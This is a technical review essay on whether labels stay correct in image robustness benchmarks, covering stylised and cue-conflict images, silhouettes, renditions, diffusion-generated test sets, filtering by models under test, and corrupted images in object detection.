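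Stylisation most obscures classes that people recognise by their surface. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, selected ten such classes from ImageNet, including strawberry, cheetah, dishrag and brain coral. If brushstrokes replace the winding folds of a brain coral, the remaining rounded lump could be a boulder. A cheetah without spots still has the outline of a big cat, but a viewer may well call it a lioness. Stylisation also replaces the object's colours with the painting's, which matters for an orange and a lemon. Brushstrokes can also hide small features, such as the folded ear tips of a Norfolk terrier.

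The problem would be worse outside ImageNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that smoothing away fine texture substantially reduced the accuracy of networks that classify aerial and satellite images. They suggest that many of the classes in these images, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves texture-like patterns. Repainting a field with the strokes of a seascape therefore leaves hardly anything that identifies it as a field.

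In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested people in the laboratory on images from Stylized-ImageNet, using 16 broad classes. The best models were more accurate than the people, so some images that people failed to recognise still had recoverable labels. But testing only these classes understates the risk that stylisation makes a label unrecoverable. Kim and colleagues point out that many of them, such as airplane and bicycle, are large, rigid objects with clear outlines, so the results do not extend to classes such as brain coral.

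The damaged labels seem to matter little for training. A ResNet-50 trained on both photographs and repainted images had a mean corruption error of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on photographs. This is a good reason to train on Stylized-ImageNet, but it does not mean that each repainted image is a fair test item.

### How cue-conflict images are made

The paintings that supply the style in Stylized-ImageNet belong to no ImageNet class, so they don't introduce a second possible label for the photograph. Cue-conflict images, such as those Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018, take their shape from one class and their texture from another.

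They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 broad classes, and 48 texture pictures, three per class. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Man-made objects rarely have a distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any source picture that at least one of the study's four networks misclassified.

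A slower style-transfer method then combined the pictures in pairs. It adjusts an image step by step until two conditions hold approximately. The image's deep network features must resemble those of the object photograph, which preserves the layout. Its Gram matrices must resemble those of the texture picture. A Gram matrix records which features tend to occur together, regardless of where:

Gram value for features i and j = sum over all positions of (strength of i × strength of j)

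The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs. Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 of them, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class. In 80 of these the shape and texture classes match, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, so there is no conflict. That leaves 1,200 images for the analysis.

Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the category they saw and added that "there is no right or wrong answer". The score is

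shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. In the paper's best-known example, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

### What the shape bias leaves out

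The formula excludes answers that match neither class, so if a network calls the elephant-skinned cat a truck, that image is not counted. Kim and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two models. One gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right, and the other gets 8% and 2%. The table applies these percentages to the 1,200 images and adds a model that picks one of the 16 classes at random.

| | Model A | Model B | Random guesser |
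|---|---|---|---|
| Shape answers | 960 | 96 | 75 |
| Texture answers | 240 | 24 | 75 |
| Answers matching neither | 0 | 1,080 | 1,050 |
| Shape bias | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Model A recognises something in every image and model B in only one out of ten, yet they have the same shape bias. Model B's value is also less certain because it is based on 120 images, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, compared with about two for model A. The random guesser has about the same shape bias as a model that weighs shape and texture equally.

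A model's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On a separate set of images that the researchers designed, the same networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture, so their higher shape bias shouldn't be read as progress towards human vision.

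The list of permitted answers also affects the result. If a network's first choice for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer to "cat", which counts as a shape answer. Kim and colleagues report that when any ImageNet class was allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on average gave the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture class for 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with any ImageNet class allowed and 40% with the restricted list. Restricting the list is defensible when comparing networks with people, who also choose from a restricted list, but the resulting shape bias depends on both the network and the list.

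### Does a cue-conflict image have one correct label?

The elephant-skinned cat comes from two source photographs, one of a cat and one of an elephant, so there is no single scene to determine which label is correct. Both labels may also be recoverable from the image. In this respect it resembles a multi-label photograph of a cat beside an elephant, but that photograph would show two complete animals, while this image takes only one property from each class.

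Geirhos and colleagues asked which cue people and networks prefer, without claiming that one answer was right. They counted a decision as "correct" if it matched either cue. A preference test doesn't need a correct label, as long as both options are visible.

Later uses of the images are harder to defend. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues includes cue-conflict images among the 17 sets on which it compares accuracy, presumably counting the shape as the right answer. A network that names the texture, "elephant", is then marked wrong, although it correctly identified one of the two classes the program put into the picture. A fairer report would give, for each model, the share of images on which it names either class and, among those, the share on which it names the shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues, who used the test in 2026 to compare ways of training networks, at least report accuracy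 next to shape bias.

### Can people see both cues?

A preference for shape or texture means little if only one of them is visible in the image. Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. They attributed this to the automatic pairing of objects and textures.

Kim and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to 22 people and asked them to name both the shape class and the texture class of each. The participants had first seen three example pictures per class. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several people agree beyond chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed about what the texture was. In some images the shape is invisible instead, as with a keyboard under elephant skin and a bear under a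 clock texture.

These two percentages imply that people could see both cues, and therefore a conflict between them, in between 20% and 42% of cases. The share would be 42% if everyone who recognised a texture also recognised the shape, and 20% if the two overlapped as little as possible. In most viewings, then, at least one of the two labels was no longer recognisable. Style transfer must have caused most of this loss, since people had recognised nearly all the original texture pictures in the 2018 study.

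The experiment had only 22 participants, whom the researchers recruited in their laboratory and through personal contacts. "Name the texture" is also an odd instruction when the texture is made of many small bottles. The gap between 78% and 42% is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact figures could easily change with another group.

They also affect how to interpret a 2018 control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues asked ten other people to ignore the shape and click on the texture class. The participants still showed a substantial shape bias, which the researchers took as a sign that shape is extremely hard to ignore. A simpler explanation for part of this bias is that participants could not identify the texture.

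### Two ways to test the cues separately

Kim and colleagues propose dropping cue-conflict images. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, are drawn as white contours on black, and the ten with a distinctive surface are shown as rearranged patches cut from inside the object. Each image therefore has one intended label. In a test with 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture, so people could still recognise the labelled class in most cases.

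For models, the benchmark averages 1/rank over the images, where rank is the correct class's position among all the model's predictions. A correct class in second place earns 1/2. Shape and texture get separate scores, which avoids the problem with models A and B. However, the shapes and textures come from different classes, so a model may score higher on one because those classes are easier for it. The benchmark also never puts the two cues in conflict, so it can't show what a model would do if they conflicted. REFINED-BIAS measures which cues a model can use, which is related to its preference between them but isn't the same.

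Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They object to cue-conflict images on three grounds. First, the texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of shape. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives far more evidence for the texture. Third, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape.

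Their own test uses 50 photographs for each of 16 classes. To disrupt the overall shape, a program cuts the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. Each of the 20 participants saw each photograph in only one version, chose from written class names, and could click "not clear". The table's first column gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the others give the percentage of that accuracy that remains.

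| | Unaltered | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear, and are not inherently biased towards texture. The basic ResNet-50 loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the 6 × 6 shuffle breaks up the parts, but only a fifth when the filter smooths the surface.

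This design has a clear advantage over cue conflict for testing label preservation, because every altered photograph has one right answer and human accuracy measures how often people can still find it. Even after the 6 × 6 shuffle, people were right about 74% of the time, compared with about 26% for the basic ResNet-50, so lost labels can explain only part of the model's errors.

The comparison between cues is weaker, because the alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different image measures, so they are only roughly comparable. A network might lose more accuracy if the filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape. The shuffle also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which may cause errors by themselves.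 Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete removal and the artefacts. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the results come from unusually clear pictures.

The two groups of critics also disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues applied Burgert and colleagues' method to ResNet-50 models whose training was meant to strengthen their use of shape, and did not find the expected change. This counts against the method only if the training had that effect, which is what a benchmark is meant to measure.

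### How much of the original finding survives?

The critics have shown that many cue-conflict images fail to display both classes. It doesn't follow that the preference for shape in people was an illusion. Suppose that people have no preference at all. They name whichever cue they recognise, and toss a coin if they recognise both. With 78% of shapes and 42% of textures recognisable, the expected shape bias is

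(0.78 − b/2) / (1.20 − b)

where b is the share of images in which they recognise both. As b goes from its lowest possible value, 0.20, to its highest, 0.42, the result goes from 68% to 73%. Poor visibility of the textures would therefore produce a considerable shape bias on its own, but nowhere near the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured. The calculation combines two experiments with different participants and instructions, so it is only a rough guide. The icons may account for some of the remaining gap, although neither group of critics repeated the original test with written names to find out.

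Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control experiment without style transfer, in which they cut a texture picture to the outline of another object, leaving the background white. The 32 participants again favoured the shape. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less than before, as one would expect if texture in the background had exaggerated their bias. The researchers described these results as harder to interpret, because such images separate shape and texture less clearly.

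Burgert and colleagues' figures even support part of the original claim. When images are smoothed, people lose about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 loses about 20%, so that network evidently depends on texture more than people do. But the evidence no longer supports the stronger view that such networks mainly use texture, or that a model with a higher shape bias has necessarily become better at seeing shapes. As a further reason for caution, Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Wolff and colleagues that blurring an ordinary classifier's input reproduced part of the human-like shape bias that other researchers had credited to generative models.

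### Silhouettes, edges and sketches

A silhouette or line drawing removes the object's texture without replacing it, so it has at most one intended label. Whether it still shows the labelled object depends on how much of the object the outline conveys.

Geirhos and colleagues made 160 silhouettes and 160 edge images from their object photographs. They checked every silhouette and corrected some by hand, because it took human judgement to fill in a car wheel but leave the hole in a doughnut open. The edge images were the uncorrected output of an edge detector. People recognised almost all the original photographs, in colour and in grey. They did much better than the four networks on silhouettes, and their lead was even larger on edge images.

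However, the 72% human accuracy on silhouettes mentioned earlier means that people failed to recognise about three in ten of them, after correction for guessing. An oven's silhouette is just a black rectangle, so more viewing time would not help people recognise it. More time probably would help with a silhouette that has a clear outline, such as a bottle seen from the side.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that people still did better than the models on sketches, silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images, so the models' errors on these sets cannot all have come from images that no longer show the labelled object. Most of the recent models that Athreya and Malladi tested now do better than people on silhouettes.

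The sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch. People tended to fail on the same ones, which suggests that the errors came from particular drawings being hard to recognise, not from brief lapses in attention. Benchmark designers could remove such drawings by showing each one to several people beforehand. The standard test on all of ImageNet's classes would need more care than the 16-class version. A pencil sketch of a bear is easy to recognise as a bear, but ImageNet has separate classes for brown bears and American black bears, and the sketch doesn't show the animal's colour.

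### Is a toy elephant an elephant?

Unlike Stylized-ImageNet, which transforms labelled photographs, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain newly collected pictures that were then assigned to ImageNet's classes, so no transformation can have made their labels wrong. Both sets still use ImageNet's list of classes, and Volkov and colleagues observe that none of the sets built on this list has re-examined it. Their rough estimate of wrong labels, discussed earlier, was much higher for ImageNet-Sketch than for ImageNet-R.

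The label list was made for photographs of real things, and it doesn't make clear whether a stone lion should be labelled as a lion or a statue. The annotators of ReImageNet met the same problem with toy guns. They labelled the depicted class and marked the object as a "rendition", a term that covers toys, drawings and other artificial likenesses. Researchers can then include or exclude such objects, depending on the question. For example, they would include the statue when testing whether a model recognises depictions of lions, but exclude it when building a system to detect live ones.

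Experiments with a fixed list of classes cannot settle whether an image still shows the labelled object. In a 16-class test, a person who sees a toy elephant will click "elephant" because "toy" is not an option. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the choice is less obvious because some classes are objects that can depict other classes. For example, "comic book" is a class, so a comic book page with a drawing of a dog has two defensible labels.

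A photograph of a bronze horse has the lighting, shadows and background of any other photograph, while a charcoal drawing of a horse has none of these. If a set of renditions contains both, a model can do well on the photographs without being able to recognise drawings, and a single accuracy for the whole set hides this even if every label is right. A model can also identify many logos from their text, since they include the name of what they depict. ReImageNet marks objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. The same mark would be useful in a set of renditions, where a correct answer might come from the caption under an unrecognisable sketch.

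## Do diffusion-generated and edited test images still match their labels?

Collections of sketches and other renditions can only include pictures that someone has already made. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates images, can produce new ones, such as a bench in a swimming pool or a knitted backpack. Several benchmarks since 2023 consist of such pictures. But because they aren't photographs of real objects, a picture generated to show a bench may not contain one.

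### How a diffusion model makes or edits an image

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a photograph with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, give the formulas (theirs is a different team from the one behind LAION-C). In simplified notation,

noisy image = a × photograph + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

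estimated photograph = (noisy image − b × predicted noise) / a

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.8, a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy pixel is 1.1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is 0.5, the original value. If it predicts 0.9, the estimate is 0.63, and the difference is content the network made up.

To create a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. The noise contains no original photograph to recover, so the model fills in whatever its training has made likely. When there is a text prompt, the model usually predicts the noise at each step both with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the text more closely.

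To edit a real photograph, the program adds a limited amount of noise and then removes it under new instructions. The less noise it adds, the more of the original layout remains. The program can also preserve an object by marking its pixels with a mask and restoring them after every step.

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and used the object's name as the label. Unlike an ImageNet label, which records that people saw the object in a photograph, this label records only what the program was supposed to draw. Because there is no real scene to check the label against, it can be judged only by human recognition and recoverability.

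Recoverability is a weak standard for generated images. If a generator draws every ladle as the same odd spoon, a network trained on its images can learn to label that spoon "ladle", even if no person would agree. When Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 extra training on 111,098 generated images, its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet's real photographs. The ObjectNet gain shows that the network learned something about the objects, but part of the larger gain on ImageNet-D may come from learning how the generator draws them.

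### How the picture and the label come apart

Label drift means that a generated or edited image no longer shows its intended class. In the simplest case, the object is missing or unrecognisable. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) gives its annotators the examples of a "saxophone" that is clearly not recognisable as one and a "hammerhead" with none of the shark's features.

Because ImageNet's classes are narrow, a generator can also easily draw something similar to the labelled class but outside it. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, can draw a different subspecies of wolf from the one in ImageNet when its prompt contains only the class name.

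A change of material, colour or style can also alter the object itself. *CNS-Bench* includes a ladybug without black dots, which the benchmark's instructions class as only partly a ladybug. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) lists "purple howler monkey" among its failures, because these monkeys are almost always black or red. An edit can even remove the labelled object when the edit's text doesn't mention it. In one photograph labelled "space bar", the program replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar.

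In the last kind of drift, the generator adds a second object. When a prompt names a place, the generator tends to add things people associate with that place. CLIP classifies one ImageNet-D picture of a bench in a swimming pool as "swimming trunks", and one of a plunger on a badminton court as "tennis racket". These answers are wrong if the picture contains only the bench or the plunger, but if the generator added a swimmer or a racket, the original label and CLIP's are both defensible, as in a multi-label photograph.

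A generated image may show the right object but not test the intended change. Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass, and a classifier recognised only 2% of them. With a method that matches ImageNet's plates more closely, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%. Stable Diffusion's plates were empty, whereas ImageNet's usually hold food, and accuracy on empty plates without grass was 6%. Grass was therefore not the main reason for the errors, even though the label "plate" was correct throughout.

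### How the benchmarks make and check their images

ImageNet-E preserves the most of the original object. Li and colleagues took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals and made eleven versions of each, with new backgrounds or with the animal resized, moved or rotated. They used a mask to put the animal's own pixels back into the edited image, so the generator cannot redraw a pug as a different breed.

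The label can still become doubtful. At the smallest size, the animal covers 5% of the picture, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224-pixel image, which may be too small to tell similar breeds apart. One version also steers the background towards whatever increases a classifier's error, which it could do by adding another object. Li and colleagues checked that the edited images stay statistically close to ImageNet, and that adding and removing noise without any other change reduces accuracy only slightly. These checks are evidence of realism, but they do not show whether people would still give the images the same label.

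LANCE redraws the whole photograph. One model captions the photograph, and a language model changes a single element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. A filter removes changes that are too close in meaning to the class name. A diffusion model then edits the picture, and a CLIP-based test checks that the change in the picture matches the change in the caption.

Vendrow and colleagues instead generate new pictures, but first learn a made-up "word" for each ImageNet class. They use textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the word until the generator reproduces the class's training photographs. This reduces the problem with the wolves. CLIP then filters out pictures that do not match the class or the requested change.

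ImageNet-D combines ordinary class names with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Its automatic step selects for difficulty by keeping only pictures that four models all misclassify. CNS-Bench also uses textual inversion and adds 14 styles and kinds of weather at adjustable strength.

| Benchmark | Automatic check or selection | Human label check | Reported fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
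| ImageNet-E | realism measures | none in the main paper | 9.2 points for complex backgrounds, 18.3 for the smallest animals |
| LANCE | text similarity and CLIP | 15 people, 50 images; label plausible for 95% | 4.2 to 8.0 points |
| Dataset Interfaces | CLIP | crowd workers pick out images of the class; no single rate in the main text | 15 points for plates in grass |
| ImageNet-D | four models must fail | students, then ten crowd workers per image; 91.09% agreement | up to 60 points |
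| CNS-Bench | CLIP and DINOv2 | 300 images, each checked twice; 1% out of class | 18 points for ResNet-50 at the greatest strength |

The percentages in the human checks are not comparable. LANCE's evaluators judged whether the original label was "still plausible", which is a looser test than naming the object. ImageNet-D's workers answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the object could be used as the named one. A deep spoon could pass as a ladle on the second question. The ImageNet-D paper does not define its agreement rate, so it is unclear whether the remaining 9% refers to answers or images.

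A 5% label error rate is large compared with the accuracy drops LANCE measures. ConvNeXt classifies 85.4% of the original photographs correctly. If 5% of the edited images no longer match their labels and the network gets all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.05 × 85.4, or 4.3 points. The measured drop was 4.2 points. By the same calculation, label errors would account for 4.0 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and 2.8 points of CLIP's 8.0-point drop.

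This is a worst case, since a network may still predict the original label for an image that no longer matches it. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such failures are too rare to matter much, which is probably right for CLIP, but their figures do not establish it for ConvNeXt. The human check also covered only 50 images, so the true error rate could be well above or below 5%.

### Filtering with the kind of model under test

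A filter based on CLIP discards images that CLIP does not associate with their labels, so it also removes many of the images that CLIP would misclassify in a later test. Suppose CLIP and a rival network each misclassify 200 of 1,000 correctly labeled images, including 50 that both get wrong. Both are 80% accurate. If the filter removes every image CLIP gets wrong, CLIP scores 100% on the remaining 800 and its rival scores 81%.

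Real filters use a similarity threshold, so the bias is less extreme, but it can affect any model trained on similar data. Stable Diffusion also encodes prompts with a CLIP-type text encoder, so a mistaken association between a word and an appearance can both produce a wrong image and let it pass the filter.

On images that people had helped to label, Dünkel and colleagues found that a CLIP-only filter removed 90% of the drifted images but also 36% of the valid ones. Their own filter combines four tests, two that compare the image with text and two that compare it with the unedited version using CLIP and DINOv2 features. It removes any image that fails at least two tests. This filter removed 88% of the drifted images and only 12% of the valid ones. ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images was also closer to its accuracy on the human-labelled images.

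The combined filter is clearly better for testing ResNet-50, which it doesn't use. It does not solve the problem for CLIP and DINOv2, which are both used in the filter and tested on the images it selects. At the greatest strength, a large CLIP model loses 5 points and a large DINOv2 model loses 6, while ResNet-50 loses 18. Much of this advantage may be real, since CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far larger collections than ImageNet. But the filter tends to keep edits that barely change their features, and a classifier built on those features will tend to give the same answer after such an edit. Comparing the models on images selected only by people would show how much of the advantage remains.

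*DecisionRobust* (2026), a newer suite of altered text and image tasks, separates label checking from the selection of difficult images more carefully. Two outside models answer each altered item without seeing the expected answer, and for most changes both must get it right. Passing this check is good evidence that the answer is recoverable, although the check also removes valid items that are too hard for the two models. Five other vision models then help to select difficult images, and the evaluation includes models that took no part in that selection.

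### Keeping only the images that models get wrong

Selecting difficult images also selects images with wrong labels, because a model that recognises what a drifted picture really shows will count as having failed. If d is the share of drifted images, and a model fails on a share f of the drifted images and a share v of the valid ones, then

drifted share after selection = d × f / (d × f + (1 − d) × v)

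In a hypothetical set of 10,000 generated images, 3% no longer match their labels. A model fails on 95% of these 300 mismatched images and on 10% of the 9,700 valid ones. A new test set containing only the model's failures would have 285 mismatched images and 970 valid ones, so 23% of its images would be mismatched.

Requiring several models to fail can make this worse. The last two rows of the table cover the case of four models, with different assumptions about how much their errors overlap.

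| Images kept | Drifted | Valid | Drifted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| One model fails | 285 | 970 | 23% |
| Four models fail together on 90% of drifted and 3% of valid images | 270 | 291 | 48% |
| Four models fail independently, each at the original rates | 244 | 1 | over 99% |

The last row is unrealistic, since the same images tend to be difficult for different models. But the more the selection depends on every model failing, the more it favors images with a shared cause of failure, such as a wrong label.

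This appears to matter in practice for ImageNet-D. A large CLIP model, one of the four used for selection, correctly classified 95.8% of the generated background images, so the candidates came from the 4.2% it got wrong. If 3% of the background images had drifted and CLIP failed on 95% of those, they would account for about two thirds of its errors. The true drift rate is unknown, and people reviewed the candidates afterwards. Reviewers who rejected 90% of the drifted images and 5% of the valid ones would bring the drifted share back to 3% in the one-model example, but only down to 9% in the example with four overlapping models.

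Selection also explains much of the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-D, apart from drift. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a CLIP model not used in the selection fell from 68.0% to 11.1% on the selected photographs, lower than its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The reported drop of up to 60 points therefore does not measure how often models fail on generated images. The large CLIP model did very well on the whole pool of generated images.

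*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that errors concentrated in this way can change a conclusion about robustness. It examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of existing images that models often misclassify, and measures effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. For 22 models that match images with text, the average was −3.7 points under the original labels and +2.1 under corrected ones. The correction raised the value on both halves of the benchmark, but the sign changed only in the overall average. The wrong labels may have counted most against models like CLIP because CLIP helped select the images, but the paper does not test this explanation.

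### When does a stronger edit become a different class?

Most generated benchmarks compare an image with and without a change, such as snow. CNS-Bench instead increases the change in steps. It uses a LoRA adapter, a compact set of adjustments to the generator's weights:

new weights = original weights + s × adapter

With s = 0, the generator produces its normal image. As s rises, the adapter moves the image towards a description such as "a fox in heavy snow". Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 1,400 combinations of class and change. They switch the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely determine the layout, so that the fox stays in roughly the same place.

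The strength s is a setting of the generator, much like ImageNet-C's severity levels. Increasing it by 0.5 made the intended change more visible, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. The setting also doesn't indicate when the fox disappears. To find out how often this happened, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 images with snow or in a cartoon style. They discarded those whose starting image was already faulty, used classifiers to accept the easy ones, and had two people judge each of the remaining 2,700 or so.

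The table's second column gives the share of images that clearly showed the class. The third shows how often, in a separate study of the finished benchmark, people could clearly identify the change. The last gives ResNet-50's accuracy on that benchmark.

| Strength s | Class clearly shown, before filtering | Change clearly visible | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | not reported | 90% |
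| 1 | 98.0% | 24% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 49% | 85% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 76% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 71.1% | 84% | 72% |

The cut-off is difficult to choose because any single limit would have to sacrifice either correct labels or a noticeable change. At a strength of 1, nearly every label is still correct, but people usually cannot tell what changed. At 2.5, they usually can, but more than a quarter of the unfiltered images no longer clearly show the class.

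Dünkel and colleagues set the maximum strength at 2.5 and keep a series of images only if the picture is valid at every strength, which left about 192,000 of 420,000 images. The comparison between strengths is fair because each starts from the same pictures. However, the filter favours subjects that resist drift, so the results may not reflect how models cope with subjects such as foxes that snow can easily hide.

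The benchmark also records a failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier stops giving the right class. Many classifiers fail abruptly at strength 1.5 in the cartoon style, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some may be predicting "comic book", which can be a defensible label for a drawing. A more reliable failure point would require also measuring the strength at which people stop accepting the original label, and counting only errors below that strength against the model.

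### Are human checks enough?

The best defence of these benchmarks is that people have checked the images and found few errors. This defence is persuasive for ImageNet-D's central claim. Even if 9% of its labels are wrong, a perfect model could still score about 91%, while ResNet-101 scores 12.6%. Most of ResNet-101's errors must therefore be on correctly labelled images.

The defence is weaker for small differences. On ImageNet-D, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scores 10.2%, and one trained with AugMix, a method that improves results on ImageNet-C, scores 8.8%. The gap is about 71 of the benchmark's 4,835 images. If 9% of the labels are doubtful, about 435 images are affected, easily enough to reverse the models' ranking.

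CNS-Bench has the lowest reported error rate, at 1% (three out-of-class images in a sample of 300), though the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.9%. The sample mixes images generated at different strengths, with about 50 at each, so if all three errors occurred at the greatest strength, the rate there would be 6%. The 1% also excludes images that only partly show the class.

Images that no longer match their labels can also be rare in the whole test set but more common among a model's errors, which are what a robustness benchmark counts. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 15% of CNS-Bench on average. If 1% of the images no longer match their labels and ResNet-50 gets all of those wrong, they make up about 7% of its errors.

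The design of the checks may also make the labels look more accurate than they are. ImageNet-D's workers knew which object to look for, and this makes it easier to see a ladle in a vague curved shape. The checks for careless answers used obvious mismatches, such as a ladle labelled "chair", so they did not test whether workers would notice a wrong kind of spoon. In a stricter check, people would name the object without being told the label. The check would also sample each edit strength separately and include enough of the images that models got wrong to estimate how many of those errors come from faults in the images.

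## What happens to the answer in detection, segmentation and visual question answering?

A badly blurred photograph of a street is still recognisable as a street, which is enough for image classification. Other tasks depend on details that the blur may have removed. A detector must locate each pedestrian, a segmentation model must find the edge of the road, and a visual question answering model may have to read a number plate.

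Fog is a good example because its effect grows with distance. In a simple physical model, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is

contrast left = e^(−β × distance)

where β measures how thick the fog is. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, ran detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with artificial fog at three strengths. The table applies the formula to its three values of β, given per metre.

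| Distance | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 50 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 150 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |

In the thickest fog, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps two thirds of their contrast. One at 150 metres keeps 5%, as little as ImageNet-C's contrast corruption leaves at level 5. A person 200 pixels tall at 20 metres is also just 27 pixels tall and perhaps 7 wide at 150 metres. ImageNet-C's level 5 defocus blur, with a disk 21 pixels across, softens the nearer person's outline but spreads the farther person into the background.

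### Boxes around objects that have vanished

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class and gives a confidence. To check a box, researchers calculate its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated one:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU reaches a threshold such as 50%. Average precision (AP) summarises, over all confidence levels, how many annotated objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are false alarms.

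Michaelis and colleagues applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severity levels each, to three detection datasets. Pascal VOC and COCO show everyday scenes, and Cityscapes shows streets. The corrupted versions are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The table gives AP in percent for two detectors of the time.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Average under corruption | Share kept |
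|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes, where Faster R-CNN kept the smallest share of its score, contains many small objects. Comparing it with COCO is reasonable because scores on both datasets are averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. Pascal VOC requires an IoU of only 50%, which allows less precise boxes, so its 60% isn't comparable with the other figures.

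Small objects are the most likely to vanish, but their boxes remain in the ground truth. Suppose a test set has 1,000 annotated pedestrians and fog completely hides 400 of them. A detector that finds every visible pedestrian with no false positives finds 60% of those annotated, so its AP cannot exceed 60%. A classification label such as "street" would still be correct for every picture.

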